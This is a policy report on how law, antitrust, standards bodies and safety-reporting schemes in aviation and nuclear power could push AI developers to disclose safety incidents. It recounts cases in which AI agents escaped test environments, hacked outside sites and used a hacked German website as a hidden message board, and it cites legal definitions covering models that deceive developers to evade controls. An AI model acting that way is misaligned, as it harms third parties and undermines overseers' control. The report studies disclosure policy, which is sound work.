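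The deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which both states define as any of four events: someone gains access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury; a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; a developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

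The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents got past the limits of their test environment, but OpenAI could argue that they did not deceive the company, or that they did not raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report. It is doubtful that either state's law would require a report on a similar break-in, even though this one was among the most informative AI accidents so far.

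*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Reuters report on another case, in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for each other. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet before Reuters published the story in September. The Hugging Face incident had come to light partly because the victim announced it. A developer can more easily keep such an incident secret when the victim is less able to investigate, and a narrow legal definition of an incident may leave the developer free to do so.

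The European code covers more. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. OpenAI has signed the code, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that a company is still testing.

California could widen its definition to include any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer system. Developers would then have to report many small events, and officials would have to sort through them. A short confidential form for minor break-ins would limit that burden and let the state learn how common such break-ins are before one causes serious harm.

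### Who may speak up

When a company decides not to report something, its staff may be the only other people who know. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter.

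The California Legislature limited the protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, though others can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, not reports to outside evaluators or journalists. It therefore might not help Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, even if his account is right.

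The EU's whistleblower rules go further by protecting some public disclosures, for instance when an authority has failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. It is less clear how much they help a researcher in San Francisco.

If the list included approved evaluators, staff could talk to them without guessing what their employer would tolerate. The evaluators would also need a duty of confidentiality, to assure employers that a departing researcher could not use them to pass trade secrets to a rival.

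### A discount for open models

The AI Act rewards some developers for opening their work. A developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on its model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Keeping these requirements makes sense because weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

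The Commission's guidelines restrict this benefit to models that developers do not charge for. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to ask permission. Many well-known open-weight models have come with such conditions.

The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes such a risk. The exemption therefore mainly benefits developers well behind the frontier. Avoiding some paperwork could persuade an undecided small company to open its model, but it is a trivial benefit to a leader that would be giving away its main product. Since released weights can't be recalled, the EU has good reason not to exempt the most dangerous models.

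### What Congress might change

Congress could override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation only days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review notes, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The suspension applied to laws specifically regulating the development of models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the suspension could reach three state laws on frontier developers, although the draft also contained whistleblower protections that New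 York lacks.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models, with a narrower override, as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft, which would have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The main federal proposals would now leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, so as of 5 December the state laws stand.

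Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations to examine developers. Its main effect on disclosure would be to make companies show evidence to an examiner they can't simply dismiss.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that withheld evidence would risk delaying its next product, and a month's delay would cost a frontier developer far more than $1 million. The company would therefore have a strong reason to produce evidence, but also a reason to choose evidence that makes the model look safe.

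The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Its sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The government could also require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. To check compliance, officials would need the measurements of research speed that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

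SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Developers would then have more reason to prevent break-ins, but they might also have more reason to hide them, because a victim can't sue without knowing which company's agent was responsible. Evaluators inside the company would make break-ins harder to hide. But most of the Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. In the meantime, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

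### When rivals are afraid to talk

A developer that wants to warn a competitor directly may worry about antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

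Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that companies may avoid working together even if they would probably win in court, because an antitrust case would be costly. He suspects this is why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, but commercial secrecy would explain that choice just as well. Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer rules, which shows that it sees a problem, but companies have other reasons to want lighter antitrust enforcement.

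The risk depends on what the companies do together. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), lists forms of cooperation such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause. It then examines four dangers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

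Sharing a method for catching a deceptive model does little to limit competition. A joint pause is a much harder case under competition law, although Felstead thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available. A company whose model failed a safety test would tell its competitors, and all of them would stop developing similar models until they had dealt with the danger. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output. OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem, because the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would probably require an agreement between them.

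Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which subjects joint research to the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk and that others can review.
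- Congress could copy a 2015 law on cybersecurity, under which companies that exchange information about cyber threats do not violate antitrust law, and extend it to the dangers of frontier AI.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old ones in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. This needs no new law, but it takes more work.

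The case against a broad exemption is that developers could use safety talks as a cover for collusion, which would look much like responsible caution from outside. Suppose three developers are each about to release a better model at a lower price. If they agree to wait six months for safety tests, customers keep paying the old price during that time, whether or not the tests find anything. The companies would also learn each other's release plans, which would help them avoid competing later. They might even agree on a safety standard that only they can afford to meet.

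Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, and his conditions for a pause would catch some abuses. Those conditions would work better if someone other than the participants decided when the danger justified a pause and when the danger had passed. For ordinary safety findings, antitrust protection could cover the technical content and exclude prices, customers and release dates. A company would lose little by leaving those details out of a report about a dangerous model.

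Congress has started with security threats, where sharing is easiest to justify. On 23 July the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to let developers share information about distillation by foreign adversaries and other national security risks. The bill includes safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour and would let the attorney general seek a court order against abuses. Roll Call reports that the June House draft would have extended the 2015 cybersecurity law. Neither measure would clearly protect a joint pause.

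### Would European investigations punish candour?

Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026, wrote that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) had already reported that the Commission asked both companies in the autumn how they contain and test their models.

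Other developers will notice if companies that disclose their accidents are investigated while those that stay silent are not. Suppose an investigation costs a developer 10, and authorities have a one in five chance of discovering an accident that it hides. If they treat disclosed and hidden accidents alike, disclosure costs 10 and silence costs an average of 2. Silence remains cheaper until the extra penalty for concealment reaches 40, which raises the cost of being caught to 50 and the average cost of silence to 10.

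European cartel enforcement encourages disclosure by letting the first company to confess escape its fine. The AI Act has no fixed discount for confessing. The Commission must take account of a developer's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine, and it can also fine developers for giving it false or incomplete information. Neither rule guarantees better treatment for a company that comes forward early. Aviation regulators do more to protect people who report errors.

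There is also a good case for investigating. The break-ins harmed outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test, and a developer should not be able to escape scrutiny by publishing its own account first. If regulators ignored every accident a company admitted to, developers that spend heavily on containing their models would be at a disadvantage to those that only apologise afterwards. OpenAI's weeks of silence about the German website also suggest that voluntary disclosure was already incomplete. An investigation could find other accidents, and the Commission can demand documents that neither company would publish.

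The Commission may have no power over these tests. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the break-ins. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a test counts as real-world when an agent that was supposed to stay in a simulation gets out, so the companies would have grounds to dispute the Commission's power.

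What the Commission penalises will largely determine how much developers disclose later. If it fines the companies for poor containment and reduces the fines because they reported promptly, other developers will have reason to prevent accidents and to admit them. If it mainly uses the published reports as evidence against the companies that wrote them, company lawyers will advise publishing less next time. The Commission could reduce that risk now by saying how much credit it will give for early and complete reports, and by asking developers that have disclosed nothing the same questions about their tests.

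## How have standards bodies and open-source projects made sharing pay?

Regulators can punish companies that hide information, but rivals have also made sharing worthwhile by agreeing on rules among themselves. If only contributors may use a common pool, mutual sharing can be a Nash equilibrium. Makers of mobile phones, memory chips and software have run such arrangements for decades, and in each one they have had to deal with companies that take more than they give. The companies running these arrangements wanted to make money, so their record is mostly about commercial success.

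### Why phone makers license their rivals

A mobile phone has to work with other companies' equipment, so manufacturers agree on a standard, a published specification that all their products follow. A company that puts its own technology into the standard helps its rivals, but it can then sell to everyone who uses the standard and charge those rivals a royalty. Take a hypothetical company that could sell $2 billion of phones a year on its own system. If it joined a standard and won 20 percent of a $20 billion market, it would sell $4 billion, and a 1 percent royalty on its rivals' $16 billion would bring in another $160 million. Companies that don't sell phones can earn royalties too. Ericsson, which left the phone business in 2012 and now sells network equipment, earned 3.3 billion Swedish kronor from licences in the last quarter of 2025.

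The patent policy of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI, 2022) requires members to make reasonable efforts to report "essential" patents in good time. A patent is essential if nobody can build a product that meets the standard without infringing it. A member that proposes a technology must also point out any of its own patents that might become essential, but it doesn't have to search its files for them.

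ETSI then asks the owner to promise, within three months, to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The owner can't withdraw the promise, and ETSI treats it as binding on anyone who buys the patent. To deter free riders, the owner may require companies seeking a licence to offer to license their own patents in return. If the owner refuses to license the patent, ETSI looks for another technology, and it stops work on the standard if there is none.

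Standards bodies require members to declare patents early because an owner's bargaining power grows once the standard is in use. Suppose a technology saves a manufacturer 10 cents a chip compared with the next best option. Before the standard is settled, no manufacturer would pay more than 10 cents a chip for it. If every factory then adopts it and switching would cost another $1 a chip, the owner could demand up to $1.10.

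FRAND's weakness is that it doesn't specify a royalty. ETSI's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPRs)* treats licence terms as a commercial matter between the companies, and courts in several countries have spent years deciding what counts as a fair royalty. Patent owners also have a reason to declare too many patents, since a long list looks impressive in negotiations.

### Rambus and the gain from staying quiet

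Rambus made its money by licensing designs for faster computer memory to chip manufacturers. It had a patent application pending when it joined JEDEC, the body that sets standards for memory chips, in February 1992. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C* (2008), an American appeals court ruling, JEDEC's 1993 standard included two technologies that Rambus later claimed, and a standard completed in 1999, three years after Rambus left, included four. Ninety percent of production followed the two standards, and from 1999 Rambus told manufacturers that they were infringing its patents.

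In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Rambus had deliberately misled JEDEC. In 2007 the FTC ordered Rambus to license the technologies for at most 0.25 percent of sales under the older standard and 0.5 percent under the newer one, and to charge nothing after three years. In 2009 Rambus was charging 3.5 percent for the newer chips, which on $1 billion of sales comes to $35 million, compared with $5 million under the FTC's cap. The FTC also told Rambus to employ a compliance officer to make sure it would disclose its patents to standards bodies.

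The appeals court threw out the order in 2008. The FTC had argued that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or made Rambus promise reasonable royalties, but the FTC couldn't say which was more likely. The court held that the deception harmed competition only if it kept JEDEC from choosing other technologies, because a company with a lawful monopoly doesn't break monopoly law merely by using deception to charge more.

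The judges also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. Those rules covered patents and pending applications, while the FTC's case seemed to depend on amendments that Rambus was still planning. Another court had already complained of "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's policy.

European regulators achieved more by negotiating. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* press release of December 2009, Rambus agreed that for five years it would charge no royalties on the two standards adopted or begun while it was a member, and at most 1.5 percent on the next two generations. The Commission made these commitments binding without ruling that Rambus had broken the law.

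Rambus still collected large payments from memory makers. IEEE Spectrum's *Rambus and Samsung Kiss and Make Up* describes a settlement under which Samsung would pay $200 million at once and $25 million a quarter for five years, a total of $700 million, and buy $200 million of Rambus shares. Rambus and Micron (2013) announced a licence worth up to $280 million over seven years. These deals also covered other Rambus patents, so the totals do not measure how much the company gained from its silence. But the penalties came at least a decade after JEDEC adopted the first standard, and the harshest one did not stand.

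A rule that AI developers must share "relevant" safety findings would invite the same dispute over unfinished work. The appeals court thought a standards body's members should be able to tell "what, when, how, and to whom" they must disclose. An AI rule could be that clear if it named the tests it covers and set a deadline that starts when a developer completes them.

### TCP/IP and OSI were open in different ways

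The internet runs on TCP/IP, a set of rules for exchanging data that researchers paid by ARPA, the US military's research agency, began developing in 1973. In the 1980s a rival, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), had more official support. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) reports that almost every government outside the United States opposed the internet and favoured OSI. Even the US Department of Commerce told federal agencies to buy computers that followed OSI from August 1990.

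OSI and TCP/IP were both open. Any interested party could help design OSI through committees of the International Organization for Standardization. A small group of ARPA contractors designed TCP/IP, but anyone could read the specifications and use them for free.

OSI's open committees made it slow and complicated. The historian Andrew Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* that some delegates had existing businesses to protect, and that IBM's delegates skilfully exploited disputes among the others. Computer engineers and telephone engineers wanted different designs, so the committees included both designs. Maathuis and Smit report in *The Battle Between Standards* that one layer of the system ended up with five versions. They also quote a trade magazine's 1987 estimate that fully checking a product against that layer would take 100 million tests.

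Free access helped TCP/IP. OSI's specifications were under copyright and companies had to buy them on paper, while students and programmers could learn TCP/IP for almost nothing. But American public money probably mattered at least as much. ARPA paid researchers to build TCP/IP into Unix, an operating system widely used at universities, and in 1983 it cut off any contractor that had not switched. From 1985 the National Science Foundation required universities to use TCP/IP if they wanted its money for an internet connection. Companies that used the protocols without contributing were not much of a problem, because taxpayers had already paid to develop them.

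TCP/IP was also available when people needed it. By 1989 it carried 15 percent of network traffic at multinational companies, compared with 2 percent for OSI. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) partly credits start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com, which built products that large organisations wanted to buy. Openness therefore explains part of the result. It made TCP/IP cheap to adopt, but OSI was open in a different way. Every interested party had a say in its design, which delayed OSI until most customers had chosen something else.

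A free standard spreads quickly, and so do its flaws. The internet's protocols won even though they were not the more secure system. Maathuis and Smit note that the internet's developers paid little attention to security until 1994, when a US government panel found its routing protocols largely unprotected.

### Copyleft and Linux

A software company's rival can copy its program, improve it and sell the result without giving anything back, a free-rider problem that phone makers can partly avoid. The programmer Richard Stallman addressed this in 1989 with the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone may use and change a program under the GPL, but whoever distributes a modified version must offer its source code (the instructions as programmers write them) on the same terms. People call this copyleft because it uses copyright to keep software open. A company that doesn't distribute its modified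 version may still keep the changes to itself.

The best-known program under the GPL is Linux, an operating system core that Linus Torvalds first released in 1991. Red Hat sells support for it, IBM sells servers that run it, Google built its Android phone software on it, and Amazon uses it in its data centres. These companies compete, but few customers choose between them because of Linux. Suppose five companies each need an operating system that costs $100 million a year to maintain. If they share one and divide the work equally, each spends $20 million and can put the other $80 million into products that customers compare.

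A company could save its $20 million by letting the other four do the work. Many companies contribute anyway, partly because each new version of Linux may break a company's private changes, which it must then pay to repair. If the maintainers accept a change into the shared version, other people help keep it working. A contributor also gets some influence over what the next version can do.

### A patent pool for Linux

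The GPL governs copying, but a company that owns a patent on a technique in Linux could still sue the people who use it. The Open Invention Network (OIN), which IBM, Sony and others set up in 2005, reduces that danger with a patent pool. Under the *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, each member lets every other member use its patents royalty-free in the "Linux System", a published list of programs. Members can also use OIN's own patents in any product.

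A member that sues another over its use of the Linux System loses its licence to OIN's own patents. A member may leave on 30 days' notice, but it gets no rights from companies that join afterwards, and its licence to OIN's patents covers only products it was already selling. Companies therefore have a good reason to stay as long as the pool keeps growing. Open Invention Network (2026) counts more than 4,000 members with over three million patents between them. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, which compete in cloud computing and AI.

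Until this year, a handful of companies funded the Open Invention Network (OIN) and everyone else joined for free. In January, OIN introduced a new agreement with an annual fee for organisations with more than $10 million in revenue. Older members keep their existing protection without paying, but they have to sign the new agreement to get protection for more than 650 newly listed programs. Members license those rights only to other members in good standing. More than 100 organisations had signed up at the launch.

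The pool has little power over a company that owns patents but makes no products. Such a company needs no licence, so OIN can't threaten to take one away. Rambus was in a similar position at JEDEC, because it earned royalties instead of making chips and so didn't need its rivals' patents.

### Companies that closed their licences

The GPL requires a company to share its changes to a program only if it distributes copies. A cloud provider that runs the program on its own servers and sells access doesn't distribute copies, so it can keep its improvements private. Many newer programs came with looser licences, which let anyone sell a closed-source version.

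This became a problem for small companies whose main product was the open program. They paid most of the programmers, while Amazon and other cloud providers, which had larger sales forces and their own data centres, could sell the same program as a service. In 2018 the database company MongoDB adopted a licence requiring anyone who sold its program as a service to publish the code for the whole service. Elastic, which makes search software, dropped its open licence in 2021. HashiCorp restricted its licence in 2023, and Redis did the same in 2024.

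The new terms did not apply to earlier versions. Amazon took the last open version of Elastic's program and developed it as OpenSearch. Amazon, Google and others did the same with Redis's database under the name Valkey. Elastic and Redis later offered an open licence again, which also requires companies that sell the program as an online service to share their changes.

IBM has had less reason to close Linux because it earns its money from the servers and services that go with the program, while MongoDB and Elastic had opened the product they were selling. AI developers that sell access to their models are in much the same position as MongoDB and Elastic when they consider releasing the weights.

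### An AI standard that rivals adopted

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is the clearest test so far of whether AI companies will share in the same way. It gives AI agents a common way to connect to outside tools, data and applications. Connecting five AI products to 1,000 tools could take 5,000 separate integrations without a standard, but only 1,005 with one, because each product and each tool has to support the protocol only once.

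Anthropic's main rivals adopted MCP. SD Times lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use it, and counts more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation (2025) announced a new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) to look after MCP and two other projects, one from OpenAI and one from the payments company Block. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic and OpenAI as leading members. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that 97 more companies had signed up by February.

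Anthropic gains when somebody writes a tool for ChatGPT that also works with Claude. Anthropic also gave up control of MCP, which assured rivals that it could not change the protocol to suit itself. As with TCP/IP, anyone may use MCP for free, and companies had working products before a formal body took charge. Rivals learn nothing from MCP about how Anthropic trains Claude, so the protocol's success is weak evidence that developers would share anything more sensitive.

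### What else could AI developers share?

AI developers could share several other things, which differ in how much sharing them would give away and how easy it would be to catch free riders.

| What developers would share | What a rival would learn | Could others spot a free rider? |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | How to connect to the product | Yes, because its own products would not connect |
| Test methods | How to measure the product | Usually, because its scores would be missing |
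| Formats for incident reports | Nothing until somebody files a report | With difficulty, because a silent company may have had no incidents |
| Model weights | The product itself, but not how to make it | With difficulty, because it can run a modified copy on its own servers |
| Training methods | How to make the product | Hardly ever, because it would use them inside its own data centre |

Test methods and report formats are the closest to shared infrastructure. A developer gains little by inventing its own format for describing an accident. A common format would make reports sent to California, New York and Brussels easier to compare, but it would not in itself give developers a reason to file them. Developers could also agree on how to run a test and still keep the questions private, as Gray Swan does.

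Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) suggests basing AI safety standards on the way mobile-phone standards developed. Companies and civil society could write the standards under government supervision and revise them as the technology changes, as phone companies did in moving from 1G to 5G. The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because a phone that doesn't meet the standard can't make calls, while an AI model that doesn't meet a safety standard works just as well and may be cheaper to run. Brookings accepts that voluntary codes fail when the least careful companies don't follow them, and wants government oversight and penalties. A standards body such as the one Demis Hassabis has proposed would also need that government backing, or customers who refuse to buy models that don't comply.

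Open weights don't bring developers the same help from outsiders that open-source software does. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can trace it in the source code and send a fix to the maintainers. Weights are billions of numbers that don't include the data or methods used to produce them. Outsiders can train a model further, but the original developer can't easily merge a hundred such versions into its next model. A copyleft licence for weights could require people to publish their modified versions, but nobody would have to explain how the original was made. The licence would also need to cover online services, since most customers use AI models through somebody else's servers.

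Training methods fit the patent system poorly. ETSI's members declare patents, but its policy excludes trade secrets. A phone company can take apart a rival's phone to check whether the rival owes it a royalty, but an AI developer that licensed out a training method would have to trust the rival to report using it. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the method secret.

Safety findings may suit a pool like OIN's better, since a developer can describe a danger or a safeguard without handing over its model. But while OIN can end a member's right to use a patent, a safety pool could not take back findings that members had already read. It could only threaten to withhold future findings, which would deter a member that expected to need them. A developer that thought it was far ahead, or a state project that did its own safety work in secret, might not care about losing access, just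 as a company that makes no products can ignore OIN.

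## How have rivals come to accept inspection in aviation, nuclear power and arms control?

Sharing safety findings with rivals is harder than licensing a patent, because a company may have to admit its own mistakes. American pilots and nuclear power companies have been sharing such findings for more than 45 years. A few governments have gone further and let a military rival's inspectors onto their bases, though far more have refused. All these arrangements are meant to prevent accidents or wars, but profits and military advantage affect what people are willing to reveal.

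### Pilots who report their own errors

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the company had no way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021).

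The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and offered to waive some penalties for those who used it. But people are reluctant to describe their own errors to an authority that can punish them, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out. In April 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead, through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, and the pilots' association AOPA describes it as a buffer between people who report mistakes and those who police aviation.

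According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a report with their name on a strip at the top. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip as proof of submission, removes anything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original. Many reports go into a public database. If a report describes an immediate hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted cross on pavement that pilots might mistake for part of the active airfield.

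A regulation quoted in NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional, they had no other violation in the past five years, and they reported it within ten days. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore loses nothing by reporting it, and gains protection in case the FAA already knows from radar.

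NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system began and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. AOPA says the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and activity during critical parts of a flight.

The number of reports doesn't measure how much safer flying has become, because it also rises when more people learn about the immunity. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a hazard. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a review by the FAA and NASA that found weaknesses in the alerts, and says the rules on confidentiality and immunity made those weaknesses harder to correct.

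In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that Chinese aviation workers also feared punishment for reporting mistakes, but that the authorities responded by increasing the punishment for failing to report. He thinks this led to equally rigorous reporting.

Removing names from reports would protect an AI developer less than it protects a pilot. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but only a few companies could have had an experimental agent break out of a test and attack a well-known website, so rivals could probably guess which one it was. An independent recipient of reports could still help the company's engineers, who may worry more about their employer than about other companies.

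### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards as well as obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's methods in 2011, when it was considering a similar body for oil companies. INPO sent about 20 people to each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. Borrowed inspectors took what they learned back to their own plants. INPO also posted useful lessons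 on a private website without naming the plant.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a site that got a 5 had to shut down. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the sites that had earned a 1.

Poor grades also cost utilities money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looked at the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and might well have lost its cover. No utility had ever left INPO. An AI developer that falls out with an outside evaluator faces no such penalty.

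INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO's complaints helped persuade the NRC to shut the plant down, and when the company submitted a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Pressure from other utilities took more than three years to produce this result, and it depended on a regulator with the power to close the plant.

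The industry's record improved greatly after 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the accident and more than 90 percent in the three years before the article. The oil spill commission adds that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that the collective rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Utility executives give INPO much of the credit, but their own industry created it. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, and no comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO.

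### Whom does confidentiality protect?

INPO doesn't release its reports to the public or the press. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), Congress's auditors at the GAO reported about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. In one case, wrongly set relief valves at three plants could have disabled a safety system. The NRC publishes its notices, so the public would have learned that other plants might have the same problem. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it left out roughly one in sixteen of the notices it would otherwise have issued.

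GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at the time. But in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had issued a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned its independence because the industry funds it.

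INPO officials told GAO that publicity would make utilities less candid and more defensive. A utility that feared public criticism might also aim only to meet the legal requirements. Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about international industry associations. The operator of a badly run plant may agree to compare its safety record with those of its peers if only they will see the result, but not if newspapers will too.

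INPO's defence is stronger because the public has another source of information. The NRC stations its own inspectors at each plant and requires them to read INPO's reports, though they may not take copies. Utilities must also report significant events to the NRC, which publishes those reports. If only INPO inspected reactors, the public would have to rely on the industry's private assessments of itself.

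Utilities could also be candid because few of them competed with each other. In 1979 most were regulated monopolies in their own regions, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its reactor. And they knew that one bad accident could close every plant in the country. Claims Journal quotes Michael Morris of American Electric Power as saying "we sink or swim together".

A serious AI accident could likewise bring restrictions on every developer, but developers compete for customers and staff, which makes them more like oil companies. When the oil spill commission considered INPO as a model, the head of the agency regulating offshore drilling warned that inspections might reveal technology that companies didn't want to share with each other.

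Even the nuclear industry may become less cohesive as new companies enter it. Camacho (2026) reports in *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers.

### How much can a state afford to reveal?

States have more to fear from inspectors than companies do, because an inspector may help an enemy plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals keep building weapons when both would save money by agreeing to stop. A state could let the other side look everywhere to prove that it was complying, but inspectors checking a base for banned weapons would also learn about its defences.

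In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G what the state gains from success compared with being caught. S is the most that the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The monitor has a chance τ of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. Success also becomes known, so the state loses its reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). If we ignore the discount for future payoffs, it keeps its word when

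(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.2, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 10. The monitor needs at least a 37.5 percent chance of detecting a secret programme. If the state could arm faster, so that λ was 0.3, the monitor would need a 71 percent chance.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because at some point the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the agreement. Suppose this happens once inspections are thorough enough to detect 60 percent of secret programmes. With λ at 0.2, the two states can agree on any level of monitoring between 37.5 and 60 percent, but with λ at 0.3, no level works for both. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether the inspected state was arming, there would be no upper limit, and the states could reach an agreement however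 tempting it was to cheat.

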